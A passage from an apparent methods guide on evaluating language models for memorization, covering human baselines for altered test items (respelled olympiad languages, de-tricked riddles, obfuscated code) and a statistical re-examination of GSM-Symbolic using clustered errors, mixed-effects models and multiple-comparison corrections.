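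Subtracting people's gap between base 10 and base 9 from a model's would also remove part of the familiarity effect being tested, because people have more practice in base 10 too.

Human baselines therefore work best when people are about equally unfamiliar with both versions. For example, a designer could recruit people who have never worked in base 8 or base 9 and compare their scores in the two. If they do equally well in both but a model does better in base 8, a likely explanation is that the model is more familiar with base 8.

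### How to run the comparison

The designer should assign people to the two versions at random. Nobody should see both versions of the same item, since the answer to one may influence the answer to the other. Giving each person some default items and some variants reduces the number of participants needed, but the mixture may alert them that some items are unusual. If people are tested on a mixture, the model should also be tested on one.

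Both groups need the same instructions, apart from the altered rule, and the same amount of practice. Practice matters a good deal and may explain why two groups of people did so differently on the same reordered alphabet. Any worked example that people see should also go into the model's prompt.

Time limits are harder to match. Wu and colleagues distinguish, as linguists do, between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they manage under particular conditions. They suggest that people with a fixed amount of time might do worse on a variant than on the default task, but not necessarily if they can think at length and revise. A limit that is long enough for the default task may be too short for the variant, so the designer should allow enough time for nearly everyone to finish both, and record how long people take. The same applies to models, and Wu and colleagues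 acknowledge that their tests may not have let models work at sufficient length.

Attention checks should be unrelated to the altered rule. Excluding people who misunderstand the rule would remove more people from the variant group than from the default group, and the groups would no longer be comparable. After each answer, the designer should also ask people whether they already knew the item, and exclude the answer if they did. The designer should fix all these exclusion rules before collecting data.

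Finally, the difference between human scores on the two versions needs a confidence interval. If two groups each give 100 answers and both get 80% right, the 95% interval for the difference is about 11 points either way, so a human drop of 10 points is still plausible. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 490 answers per group, and more if each person answers several questions. If researchers used human solve rates to match the two sets, as they did for GSM1k, they should use a new group of people for the final comparison.

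### Respelled languages: LingOly-TOO

In a typical linguistics olympiad problem, students see phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and translate new phrases. The problem sheet contains everything they need. But a language model may have learned the language from the web, and can then translate without working out the grammar.

To prevent this, *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) respelled the languages in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. This is a surface perturbation because it changes the spelling but not the solution steps. For each problem, experts listed the letters and letter combinations that stand for single sounds, such as "sh" in English. They then identified the relationships between sounds that the solution depends on and wrote rules for which letters could change places. Software drew random swaps that obeyed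 these rules and applied them throughout the problem.

One of the problems shows why the rules are needed. The Turkish ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. Shuffling the vowels freely would break this pattern, so the rules allow vowels to be swapped only in pairs. If e and i swap with o and u, with the consonants unchanged, *evsiz* ("homeless") becomes *ovsuz*, and the ending still matches the vowel before it. The rules also preserve people's names and any borrowed words that help solvers get started. The problem text calls the language "Language X".

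Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad each checked one respelled version of six problems. Both confirmed that the same steps still solved them. One thought the respelled problems marginally harder because the language looked less familiar, while the other saw no difference. Both already knew the original problems, which helped them judge whether the steps were the same but made it harder to judge how difficult a newcomer would find them.

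*From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) avoided this weakness in a related test that converted olympiad puzzles to a different format. Its two solvers were experienced competitors who hadn't seen the UK puzzles before. Across 16 pairs, their scores didn't decline overall on the converted versions. Two solvers are too few to measure a difference of a few points in difficulty, though they can show that the puzzles are solvable.

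To test whether the variant was harder, Khouja and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 172 people on the six problems. The participants were monolingual English speakers with a university degree, so they were about equally unfamiliar with both spellings. Each worked on one problem for 30 to 45 minutes, and high scores earned a bonus. To discourage cheating, the researchers changed some of the words and showed the questions as images. They also asked participants at the end to name the language, since anyone who could name such an obscure language had probably looked it up or used a language model.

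People averaged 21.7% on the original problems and 16.0% on the respelled ones, a drop of 5.7 points. Adjusting for how many people received each problem gives a drop of 5.8 points, with a standard error of 3.07 and a 95% interval from a drop of 11.8 points to a rise of 0.2. Excluding suspected cheaters and people who gave largely blank or irrelevant answers hardly changed the estimate.

The table compares this drop with the models' drops. Its last column uses the odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong answer) because a 6-point drop is relatively larger for a group that starts at 22% than for one that starts at 59%.

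| Solvers and problems | Original | Respelled | Drop in points | Drop in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, six easy problems | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 | 31% |
| Average model, same six, main text | 45% | 37% | 8.6 | About 30% |
| Average model, same six, appendix | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 | 54% |
| Best models, all 82 problems | About 59% | 48% | About 11 | 36% |

The paper gives two figures for the models' drop on the six problems, perhaps because the appendix averages an older set of models. The human drop is 66% of the smaller figure and 44% of the larger one. According to the main text, reasoning models dropped about as much as people did, so the variants' greater difficulty could explain all of the reasoning models' drop on these six problems.

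The human drop would account for about half of the best models' 11-point drop on the full set, or for most of it if the drops are measured in odds. Neither figure is reliable, because the six problems were among the easiest and the interval around the human drop is wide enough that difficulty could explain none of the models' drop or all of it. Khouja and colleagues say that the models' drop shouldn't be attributed solely to knowledge of the languages.

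The low starting score also makes the human drop hard to interpret. Random answers would have scored 9.2% on average, and only half the participants beat that level. Someone who can't solve the original problem has almost no room to do worse on the respelled one, so stronger solvers might have shown a larger drop. Looking only at people who beat chance doesn't solve this, because 57% of the original group did so but only 43% of the respelled group, and the remaining participants are no longer randomly split between the two versions. A better trial would recruit stronger solvers who don't know the original problems. It would also need about four times as many people to halve the width of the interval.

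Other results in the paper are better evidence that models used their knowledge of the languages. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got about 7% of the harder-to-guess answers right in the original spelling, compared with 1% after respelling. For example, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples to learn from. On the two hardest levels, respelling also lowered scores more for languages with more speakers. Extra difficulty would explain this only if respelling added more difficulty for widely spoken languages than for rare ones.

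Scores also fell on five problems from 2025 that weren't yet online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 25% to 20% and GPT-4o from 16% to 9%. Five problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the models couldn't have memorized the answers, so knowledge of the language is a more likely cause of the drop than memorization.

### Riddles without the trick

People did better on the altered items in *The Riddle Riddle* than on the originals, so it is much less likely that the models made errors because the altered items were harder. Psychologists and computer scientists at Princeton University collected 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night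 stay.

Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. A hundred adults came to the university and answered six items each, three original riddles and three altered ones, without a time limit.

| | Riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

If difficulty were the main influence on the models, they should have done better on the altered riddles too. Their errors also suggest a cause, since 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles relied on a trick or an unusual reading. The 64-point difference between the models' gap and the human gap is not a useful measure of overfitting. The original riddles were hard for people partly because they had to find the trick, while the models had probably read many of the answers.

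A memory test supports this explanation. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 reproduced only 3%. The models that remembered more riddles also solved more, but with only nine models, this could simply mean stronger models are better at both.

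Comparing individual riddles is more informative. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General ability can't easily explain the second result. But a model can remember a riddle and still solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but lost about 10 points on the altered versions, while Claude lost more than 60.

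The researchers had planned to accept one answer per item, but found that some items had two valid answers. For example, the cowboy who leaves on Sunday could have arrived just after midnight and left later that morning. Accepting such answers raised people's scores from 36.7% to 50.5% on the original riddles and from 77.4% to 80.5% on the altered ones. Models and people differed in the same direction under either scoring rule.

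A lenient answer key can also give credit for the behaviour the test is meant to detect. For the altered cowboy riddle, the key accepts the answer that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on Monday. This answer is logically possible, but a model reciting the old trick might also give it. The researchers therefore recorded the type of reasoning separately from accuracy. Models used a trick in 49.7% of their responses to altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people.

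People and models were tested under different conditions. People could think for as long as they liked, whereas the models answered without extended reasoning and were prompted for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the study compares models' performance under a tight budget with people's under a loose one. People also saw both kinds of item in one session, which may have shown them that a plain answer was acceptable, while models saw each item alone. The result is good evidence about models that answer immediately, but it doesn't show how often they would make these mistakes after working through the question.

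### When a disguise adds real work: obfuscated code

Testing people can also show that a seemingly harmless change makes a task harder. For example, obfuscated code does the same thing as the original but is rewritten to be difficult to read. Because the output is the same, an evaluator might treat the two versions as equivalent and attribute any drop in a model's score to memorization.

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short programs in Python and JavaScript. Each program had five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with a restructured order of execution, and one with both new names and restructuring. The students had 75 minutes for 12 questions, and nobody saw two versions of the same program.

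Participants took about 140 seconds on average for an original program and roughly a minute longer for an obfuscated one. Accuracy fell from 40.5% on the originals to 31.1% on programs with both changes. Restructuring can replace a plain comparison such as `x == y` with a call to a function stored elsewhere in the program, so a reader has to look up each operation before applying it. A language model that understood the program perfectly would also have to follow these extra steps.

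The drop in accuracy is less certain than the extra time. The 9.4-point difference comes from 131 answers to original programs and 119 to the most heavily altered ones. Treating these answers as independent gives an interval from a drop of about 21 points to a rise of 2. Meaningless names lowered accuracy in JavaScript from 43% to 21%, but raised it in Python from 38% to 53%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged wrong guesses and removing them made students follow the code more carefully. Chance could also have contributed, since each of these groups had only about 60 answers.

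In Python, students answered more accurately on renamed programs but took longer, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that renaming makes programs easier. This is another reason to record time as well as accuracy, since a model with a fixed limit on its working may lose points on a variant only because it takes longer.

### When people and models find different things hard

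These comparisons all assume that people's difficulties are a useful guide to a model's, but there are good reasons to doubt this. A model can reread text that people have to remember. It also reads tokens instead of letters, so an unfamiliar spelling may cause it trouble that people don't have. The dispute about letter strings raised the same problem, since counting positions may be easy for people but hard for a model.

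Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested the assumption by giving the same programs to seven small models. For the four reasoning models, programs that people found hard tended to be hard for the model too, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The other three, trained to follow instructions or write code, had correlations between 0.02 and 0.10.

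How hard people find a program is therefore a partial guide to how hard reasoning models find it, but it was almost no guide for the other three models. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because each version of each program had only about six human answers, which makes the scores noisy and weakens any correlation. All seven models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current frontier models.

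The type of change matters as well. The table shows percent accuracy for people and the two most accurate models.

| Version of the program | People | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Restructured | 34.1 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Renamed and restructured | 31.1 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

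With both changes, people lost 9 points and the two models lost 8 and 12, so extra work could explain most or all of the models' drop. With misleading names, people lost only 2 points, while the models lost 12 and 11. This fits the models relying on names instead of following the code. However, the human figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so misleading names may have lowered people's scores just as much.

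Despite this objection, a human baseline is useful because it can reveal difficulties that would affect almost any solver, such as a missing fact, an ambiguous question or several extra steps. It can't rule out a difficulty peculiar to models, so the designer has to test the model itself on the suspected ability.

Khouja and colleagues tested whether respelled problems are harder for models because of the way models divide text into tokens. They gave Aya 23, a multilingual model, the foreign words split into single letters or with dashes between the letters. Neither change raised its score on the respelled problems, which suggests that the usual tokens weren't the main obstacle. But Aya scored only 5% on those problems to begin with, and single letters may be just as unfamiliar to it, so this test can't rule out that tokens are the main obstacle for stronger models.

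A model can also act as its own control. Malek and colleagues did this by moving their trivial versions of famous puzzles to new settings. Across the nine models, the average score was 68% on the famous puzzles, 52% on the trivial versions and 62% in the new settings. Differences between people and models can't explain the 10-point gain from changing the setting, because no people took part. But the new wording might be clearer than the old, which could also raise scores.

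A human baseline measures how hard the variant is, but it doesn't set a standard for models. Wu and colleagues point out that imitating people need not be a goal for language models. If a model loses as many points on the variant as people do, the drop is weak evidence of overfitting, but the model still does worse on the variant than on the default task. Someone who needs correct sums in base 9 would care about that even if most people made the same mistakes.

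## Analysing the gap: the re-examination of GSM-Symbolic

Even when difficulty is matched and the items are sound, a gap between two scores can be due to chance, and poorly chosen statistics can make such a gap look certain. The main question set of GSM-Symbolic is a useful example because other researchers have reanalysed its published scores and rerun its questions, and reached different conclusions.

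Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems from GSM8K, turned each into a template, and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. This gave them 5,000 altered questions, in 50 sets of 100, to compare with the 100 originals. Of the 25 models they tested, 22 scored lower on the altered questions, most of them by 3 to 12 points. Changing only the names had little effect, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the models' training data.

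Some of the published scores look like copying errors. Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version, Gemma-7b-it, have different scores on the originals (50% and 33%) but the same average (25.6%) and spread on the altered questions. Four other pairs of related models also have identical figures. In a rerun published in 2026, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the altered questions, so its reported 24-point drop, the largest in the study, was probably not real.

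### One score treated as a fixed number

For each drop, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 set scores differed from the score on the originals. For Gemma2-9b, the 50 scores averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 2.99 points. The standard error of that average is $2.99/\sqrt{50}=0.42$ points, so the original score of 87% is almost 19 standard errors above that average.

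But the 87% comes from only 100 questions, and another 100 of the same kind could easily have given 84% or 90%. If the model were equally good at both versions and every question were an independent draw, the difference between its scores on the 100 originals and the 5,000 altered questions would have a standard error of about 4.1 points. Gemma2-9b's 7.9-point drop is slightly less than two standard errors, just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

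Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this criticism in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. Using a test that allows for chance in both scores, they found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered questions (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model), and that Llama3-8b did significantly better. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are among the models with apparently copied scores, which leaves Phi-2 and the Mistral model as the two with significant differences.

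They also looked at the models together, since many small drops in the same direction can be convincing even if none is alone. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so they chose one model per family. The drop was barely significant with the largest model from each of seven families (P = 0.047) and not significant with the smallest (P = 0.078).

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who truly understands a school problem should solve it whatever names it contains, so they see no reason to treat each answer as a matter of chance. They concede that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions. Their reply is a reasonable argument for measuring consistency, but a model can be inconsistent without having a gap, like the erratic solver of the knights-and-knaves puzzles.

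### Why 5,000 questions are not 5,000 observations

Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 100 templates, whatever the numbers, and never solves the other 20. It gets 4,000 of the 5,000 altered questions right. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{5000}}\approx 0.6\ \text{points}.$$

But the test gives only 100 independent results, one for each template. Its 80% score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=4$ points as an estimate of how well the model solves school problems in general, and the extra versions of each template do not reduce that error.

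Real models fall between this case and full independence. If $m$ is the number of versions per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same template, $N$ questions are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 questions are worth about 196.

Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured their effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on a mathematics test with the same problems in several languages. The mistake remains common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a recent study by Messing found that typical evaluation software reports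 standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Shared templates can also make a comparison more precise. A model that always solves the same 80 templates should solve exactly the 80 originals they came from, so even a small gap would be informative. An analysis that treats the original and altered questions as unrelated loses this precision and may miss a real drop. Ivanova and colleagues had to analyse them this way because they didn't have the scores for individual templates.

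Clustering also explains the variation between sets that Mirzadeh and colleagues found noteworthy. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, but the standard deviation between sets was only 2.99 points, compared with the 4.1 expected for sets of 100 independent answers at 79% accuracy. The scores varied less than they would have with independent questions because every set used the same templates.

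### A model that keeps each template together

The rerun from 2026 tested 20 of the original 25 models, all with openly available weights, and analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model. In the notation of the statistics language R, it is

$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1\,|\,\text{Id}).$$

Written out, this means

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Variant}+u_{\text{Id}}.$$

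The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, so $\beta_1$ measures the effect of the alteration. The term $u_{\text{Id}}$ allows some templates to be easier than others. The model is called "mixed" because it combines effects that are the same for all templates, such as $\beta_1$, with random effects that vary by template.

Researchers usually report $e^{\beta_1}$, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that altering a question halves the model's odds of solving it. If the model solves a template 90% of the time, its odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is a success rate of 82%. If it solves a template 50% of the time, its success rate falls to 33%. These ratios apply to a single template and are usually further from 1 than a ratio calculated from overall scores, because templates that the model always or never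 solves bring the overall ratio closer to 1.

This model lets templates differ in difficulty but assumes that altering them affects them all equally. That is doubtful, since new numbers may make one problem much harder and leave another's difficulty unchanged. In the rerun, scores on the original and the average altered version differed by more than 80 points for between 2 and 10 of the 100 templates, depending on the language model.

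Resampling by template guards against this problem. A program draws 100 times from the 100 templates with replacement, so some templates appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes the template's original question and all 50 altered versions. The program fits the model to this new collection, records $\beta_1$, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the recorded values form the confidence interval. Drawing single questions instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

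The 2026 analysis used up to 2,000 resamples for each result. A quicker textbook method gave a different answer about significance in 14 of 132 cases, and in 11 of those the effect was significant only with the quicker method.

Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the altered questions, but the drop was significant for only eight. That is more significant drops than the earlier critique found, as expected, since this analysis uses the shared templates.

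### Larger numbers in the altered questions

A drop in accuracy might also come from harder arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to the originals but widened them slightly to get 50 versions of each template. To measure the result, the 2026 analysis added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

$$\gamma=\sum_i \log_{10} n_i.$$

One of the originals is about toys. There are 62 in total, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The solver has to find the number of balls, which is 14. For this question,

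$$\gamma=\log_{10}62+\log_{10}31+\log_{10}8+\log_{10}9\approx5.14.$$

One of the altered versions has 238 toys, including 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings, which leaves 90 balls. Its total is

$$\gamma=\log_{10}238+\log_{10}71+\log_{10}47+\log_{10}30\approx7.38.$$

Multiplying any one number by ten adds 1 to γ. The measure is crude because it leaves out carrying, fractions and the kind of calculation, but it is higher for the second problem, which has larger numbers.

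Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the published template for this question allows totals only from 100 to 500 and answers only from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original question. Across the whole set, the 2026 analysis compared the numbers in the original and altered questions using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two in the share of numbers at or below any given value. The statistic was 0.12, meaning that at the value where the difference is largest, the share is 12 percentage points lower in the altered questions.

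Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked this and concluded that the ranges hadn't grown enough to matter. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's written working and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. At those rates, the chance of getting four independent calculations all right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%. This 2.3-point loss is small compared with the 7.9-point drop they reported for that model, but it is about two-thirds of the 3.4-point drop in the rerun.

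The 2026 analysis then added γ to the mixed-effects model to compare original and altered questions with numbers of similar size. The table shows the eight language models with a significant drop.

| Model | Original → altered (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for γ | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 → 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
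| Gemma-2b | 19 → 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69 → 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31 → 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36 → 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Half of the drops lost their significance at the 5% level, but the change in the estimated effect is a better guide to how much number size explains. The estimated effect shrank considerably for Phi-3.5-mini and the Mistral model, but hardly changed for Gemma-2b. Gemma-2b's final odds ratio of 0.49 is the same as Mathstral's, which is still significant because its confidence interval is narrower.

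### Letting a computer do the arithmetic

Another way to separate arithmetic from reasoning is to ask the model for a short program and let a computer run it. The program does every calculation correctly, but a wrong method still produces a wrong answer.

One reply to the problem with 238 toys contains both kinds of error. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 made an arithmetic error, adding 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from this sum, rather than the reverse. This gave −80, and the model concluded that the problem was faulty. A computer would have added correctly, but subtracting in that order would still have given a negative answer, −90.

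The 2026 analysis tested the eight models with four new prompts, two that asked for a written solution and two that asked for a Python program. The structured versions also asked the model to list the given numbers and the quantity to find. The table shows percent accuracy on the original and altered questions for three of the models.

| Prompt | Phi-2 | Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
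| The original study's prompt | 60 → 39.7 | 87 → 79.4 | 69 → 61.1 |
| Simple text | 45 → 37.0 | 73 → 72.8 | 67 → 61.5 |
| Structured text | 63 → 46.0 | 77 → 76.2 | 72 → 71.2 |
| Simple code | 63 → 66.6 | 81 → 76.6 | 68 → 65.8 |
| Structured code | 66 → 63.8 | 83 → 80.1 | 68 → 67.9 |

The clearest case is Phi-2, whose accuracy dropped significantly with all three text prompts but not with either code prompt, so it could usually set up the altered problems and made its extra mistakes in the arithmetic. Larger numbers also significantly lowered accuracy in four to six of the eight models, depending on the text prompt, but in none with either code prompt.

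For Gemma-2-9b, the drop had almost disappeared with structured text, before a computer did any of the arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the original prompt led this model to repeat patterns from its training data. Chance could also explain the change, because they retested only the eight models with significant drops, and such drops tend to shrink on a retest. Scores on items kept because a model solved them tend to shrink for the same reason. Running all 20 models with every prompt would have avoided this problem.

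Asking for code also changes the task, because a model can fail by writing a program that doesn't run. Excluding these failures changed whether the result was significant for only two of the eight models, both with the simple code prompt.

### When larger numbers also disrupt the reasoning

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that large numbers cause errors in method as well as slips in arithmetic. Allowing for number size would be clearly right if they caused only slips in arithmetic. GSM-Ranges, their question generator, replaces the numbers in 100 GSM8K problems at six levels of size. At the lowest level, each new number has as many digits as the old one. At the highest, the numbers run from one million to ten million, so a dance teacher may give 3,124,213 classes a day.

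The researchers classified wrong answers by having GPT-4o translate the model's reasoning into a program without correcting its logic. If the program gave the right answer, the model had made only an arithmetic or copying error. Otherwise, they counted a logical error. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

The table shows the percentage of answers with a logical error.

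| Model | Original numbers | Same number of digits | 100 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 24.3 | 30.9 | 38.5 |
| WizardMath 7B | 7 | 8.1 | 14.0 | 19.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The second column of figures is the fairest test of whether models recalled the original questions, because it uses new numbers that are no longer than the original ones. It shows no consistent rise in errors. Gemma 2 2B's rate of logical errors was 6 points higher than on the originals and Phi-3 Mini's was 2 points lower, but each original figure is based on only 100 answers and could easily be off by several points.

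Replacing same-length numbers with numbers between 100 and 1,000 raised logical errors by 1.4 to 6.6 points in all nine models that answered the full set. The model o3-mini answered only 100 questions at each level, too few to show a change this small. Many of the altered GSM-Symbolic questions also replaced small numbers with three-digit ones, so a rise of this size could account for a good part of the reported drops.

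Whether to remove this effect depends on the claim under test. If the claim is that models remember published questions, number size is a confound and the analysis should account for it. If the claim is that a model's method works only with familiar kinds of numbers, failing to follow the method when the numbers grow is part of the effect being tested, and adjusting for γ would hide it. In that case, Shrestha and colleagues' separate count of logical errors is more useful. They also found that when they took up to 48 attempts at each problem, the correct logic appeared almost as often with the largest numbers as with same-length ones. So the models they tested this way could still find the right method with large numbers, but less reliably.

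### What a non-significant result leaves open

The 2026 analysis shows that the original evidence was weaker than it looked, but the other 12 models may still have had a gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, lost 7.1 points, slightly more than Mathstral. Its odds ratio was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.07, so the data are compatible with either a very large drop or none.

The re-examination tested only older models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. It left out GPT-4o and the two o1 models, partly because of cost. Its conclusions about which models had a gap therefore don't carry over to current frontier models, though its criticism of the statistics applies to a test of any model.

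The rerun also failed to reproduce many of the original scores. Some differed by more than 20 points, perhaps because Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't recorded the exact version of each model. An evaluator should therefore publish the model version and the full prompt along with the items and replies.

### Choosing the analysis before running the test

An evaluator who pairs each default item with its variant should analyse the difference within each pair. Suppose a model answers 200 school problems and one altered version of each, scoring 90% on the originals and 85% on the altered versions. The table shows two ways this could happen.

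| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 166 | 153 |
| Only the original right | 14 | 27 |
| Only the altered version right | 4 | 17 |
| Both versions wrong | 16 | 3 |

If $b$ is the number of pairs with only the original right, $c$ the number with only the altered version right, and $n$ the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

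The standard error of the 5-point gap is 2.1 points for model A, so the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1 and excludes zero. For model B the standard error is 3.3 points, and the interval runs from −1.5 to 11.5. The two models have the same scores, but only model A's gap is distinguishable from chance, because many of model B's answers changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

Even model A's gap would be doubtful if the 200 pairs came from 20 templates with ten pairs each. If the differences within a template had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would nearly double to 4 points, and the interval would run from about −3 to 13.

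**Sample size.** The number of templates needed to detect a gap follows from a formula that Miller gives for comparing two models, which also works for two versions of a test:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_d^2/K_d+\sigma_v^2/K_v\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here δ is the smallest gap the evaluator wants to detect, and the two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The variance of the true gap across templates is $\omega^2$. $K_d$ and $K_v$ are the numbers of default and altered questions per template, and $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the average variances of single answers within a template.

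In a design like GSM-Symbolic's, $K_d$ is 1 and $K_v$ is 50. For a model that scores about 80%, plausible values would be 0.01 for $\omega^2$ and 0.08 for both $\sigma^2$ terms. With these values, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 290 templates. With 100 templates, the smallest gap the test would reliably detect is about 8.5 points, which is larger than most of the drops in the original study.

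Writing 500 altered versions of each template instead of 50 would barely help, because most of the noise comes from the single original question. A test of base-9 addition can avoid this problem, because a program can generate as many base-10 sums as base-9 ones. A test of whether models remember published questions has only one original per template, so the designer needs more templates.

The choice between percentage points and log-odds matters most when the default score is near 100%. In the original study, GPT-4o-mini fell from 95% to 91.7% and Mistral-7b-v0.1 from 48% to 41.1%. Mistral's drop is about twice as large in percentage points. But GPT-4o-mini's odds of a correct answer fell by 42% and Mistral's by 24%, so GPT-4o-mini's drop is about twice as large in log-odds. Percentage points are easier to understand and show how many more errors a user would see. Log-odds are usually better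 for comparing models with very different default scores, but they become unstable when a model makes only one or two mistakes. Reporting both lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the scale.

Testing 20 models at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average if none has a gap. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest P-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. In the 2026 analysis, Phi-3.5-mini had the second smallest of 20 P-values, 0.013, which becomes 0.25. Only Phi-2's drop remains significant after this correction, so the headline figure of eight models is an uncorrected count. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings and is usually less strict, gives the same result.

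The correction should cover every comparison the evaluator makes, including those left out of the final report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this automatically and can also calculate sample sizes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) takes another reasonable approach, applying the correction to a stated list of primary tests and labelling the rest exploratory.

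Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should write down a rule for what counts as a gap. The rule needs a smallest gap that matters, say 3 points, based on how large a gap the remaining confounds could plausibly produce. If the whole confidence interval is above 3 points, the evaluator reports a gap. If the whole interval is between −3 and 3, the evaluator reports that there is no gap of practical importance. Any other result is undecided. Model A's result, with an interval of 0.9 to 9.1 points, would be undecided even though the interval excludes zero.

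*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes such limits in advance, and adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For number bases, the evaluator could generate two sets of base-10 sums with the same program and run them through the full analysis. If repeated runs show a gap much more often than the chosen false-alarm rate, the standard errors are too small or the two sets differ in some way the designer has missed.
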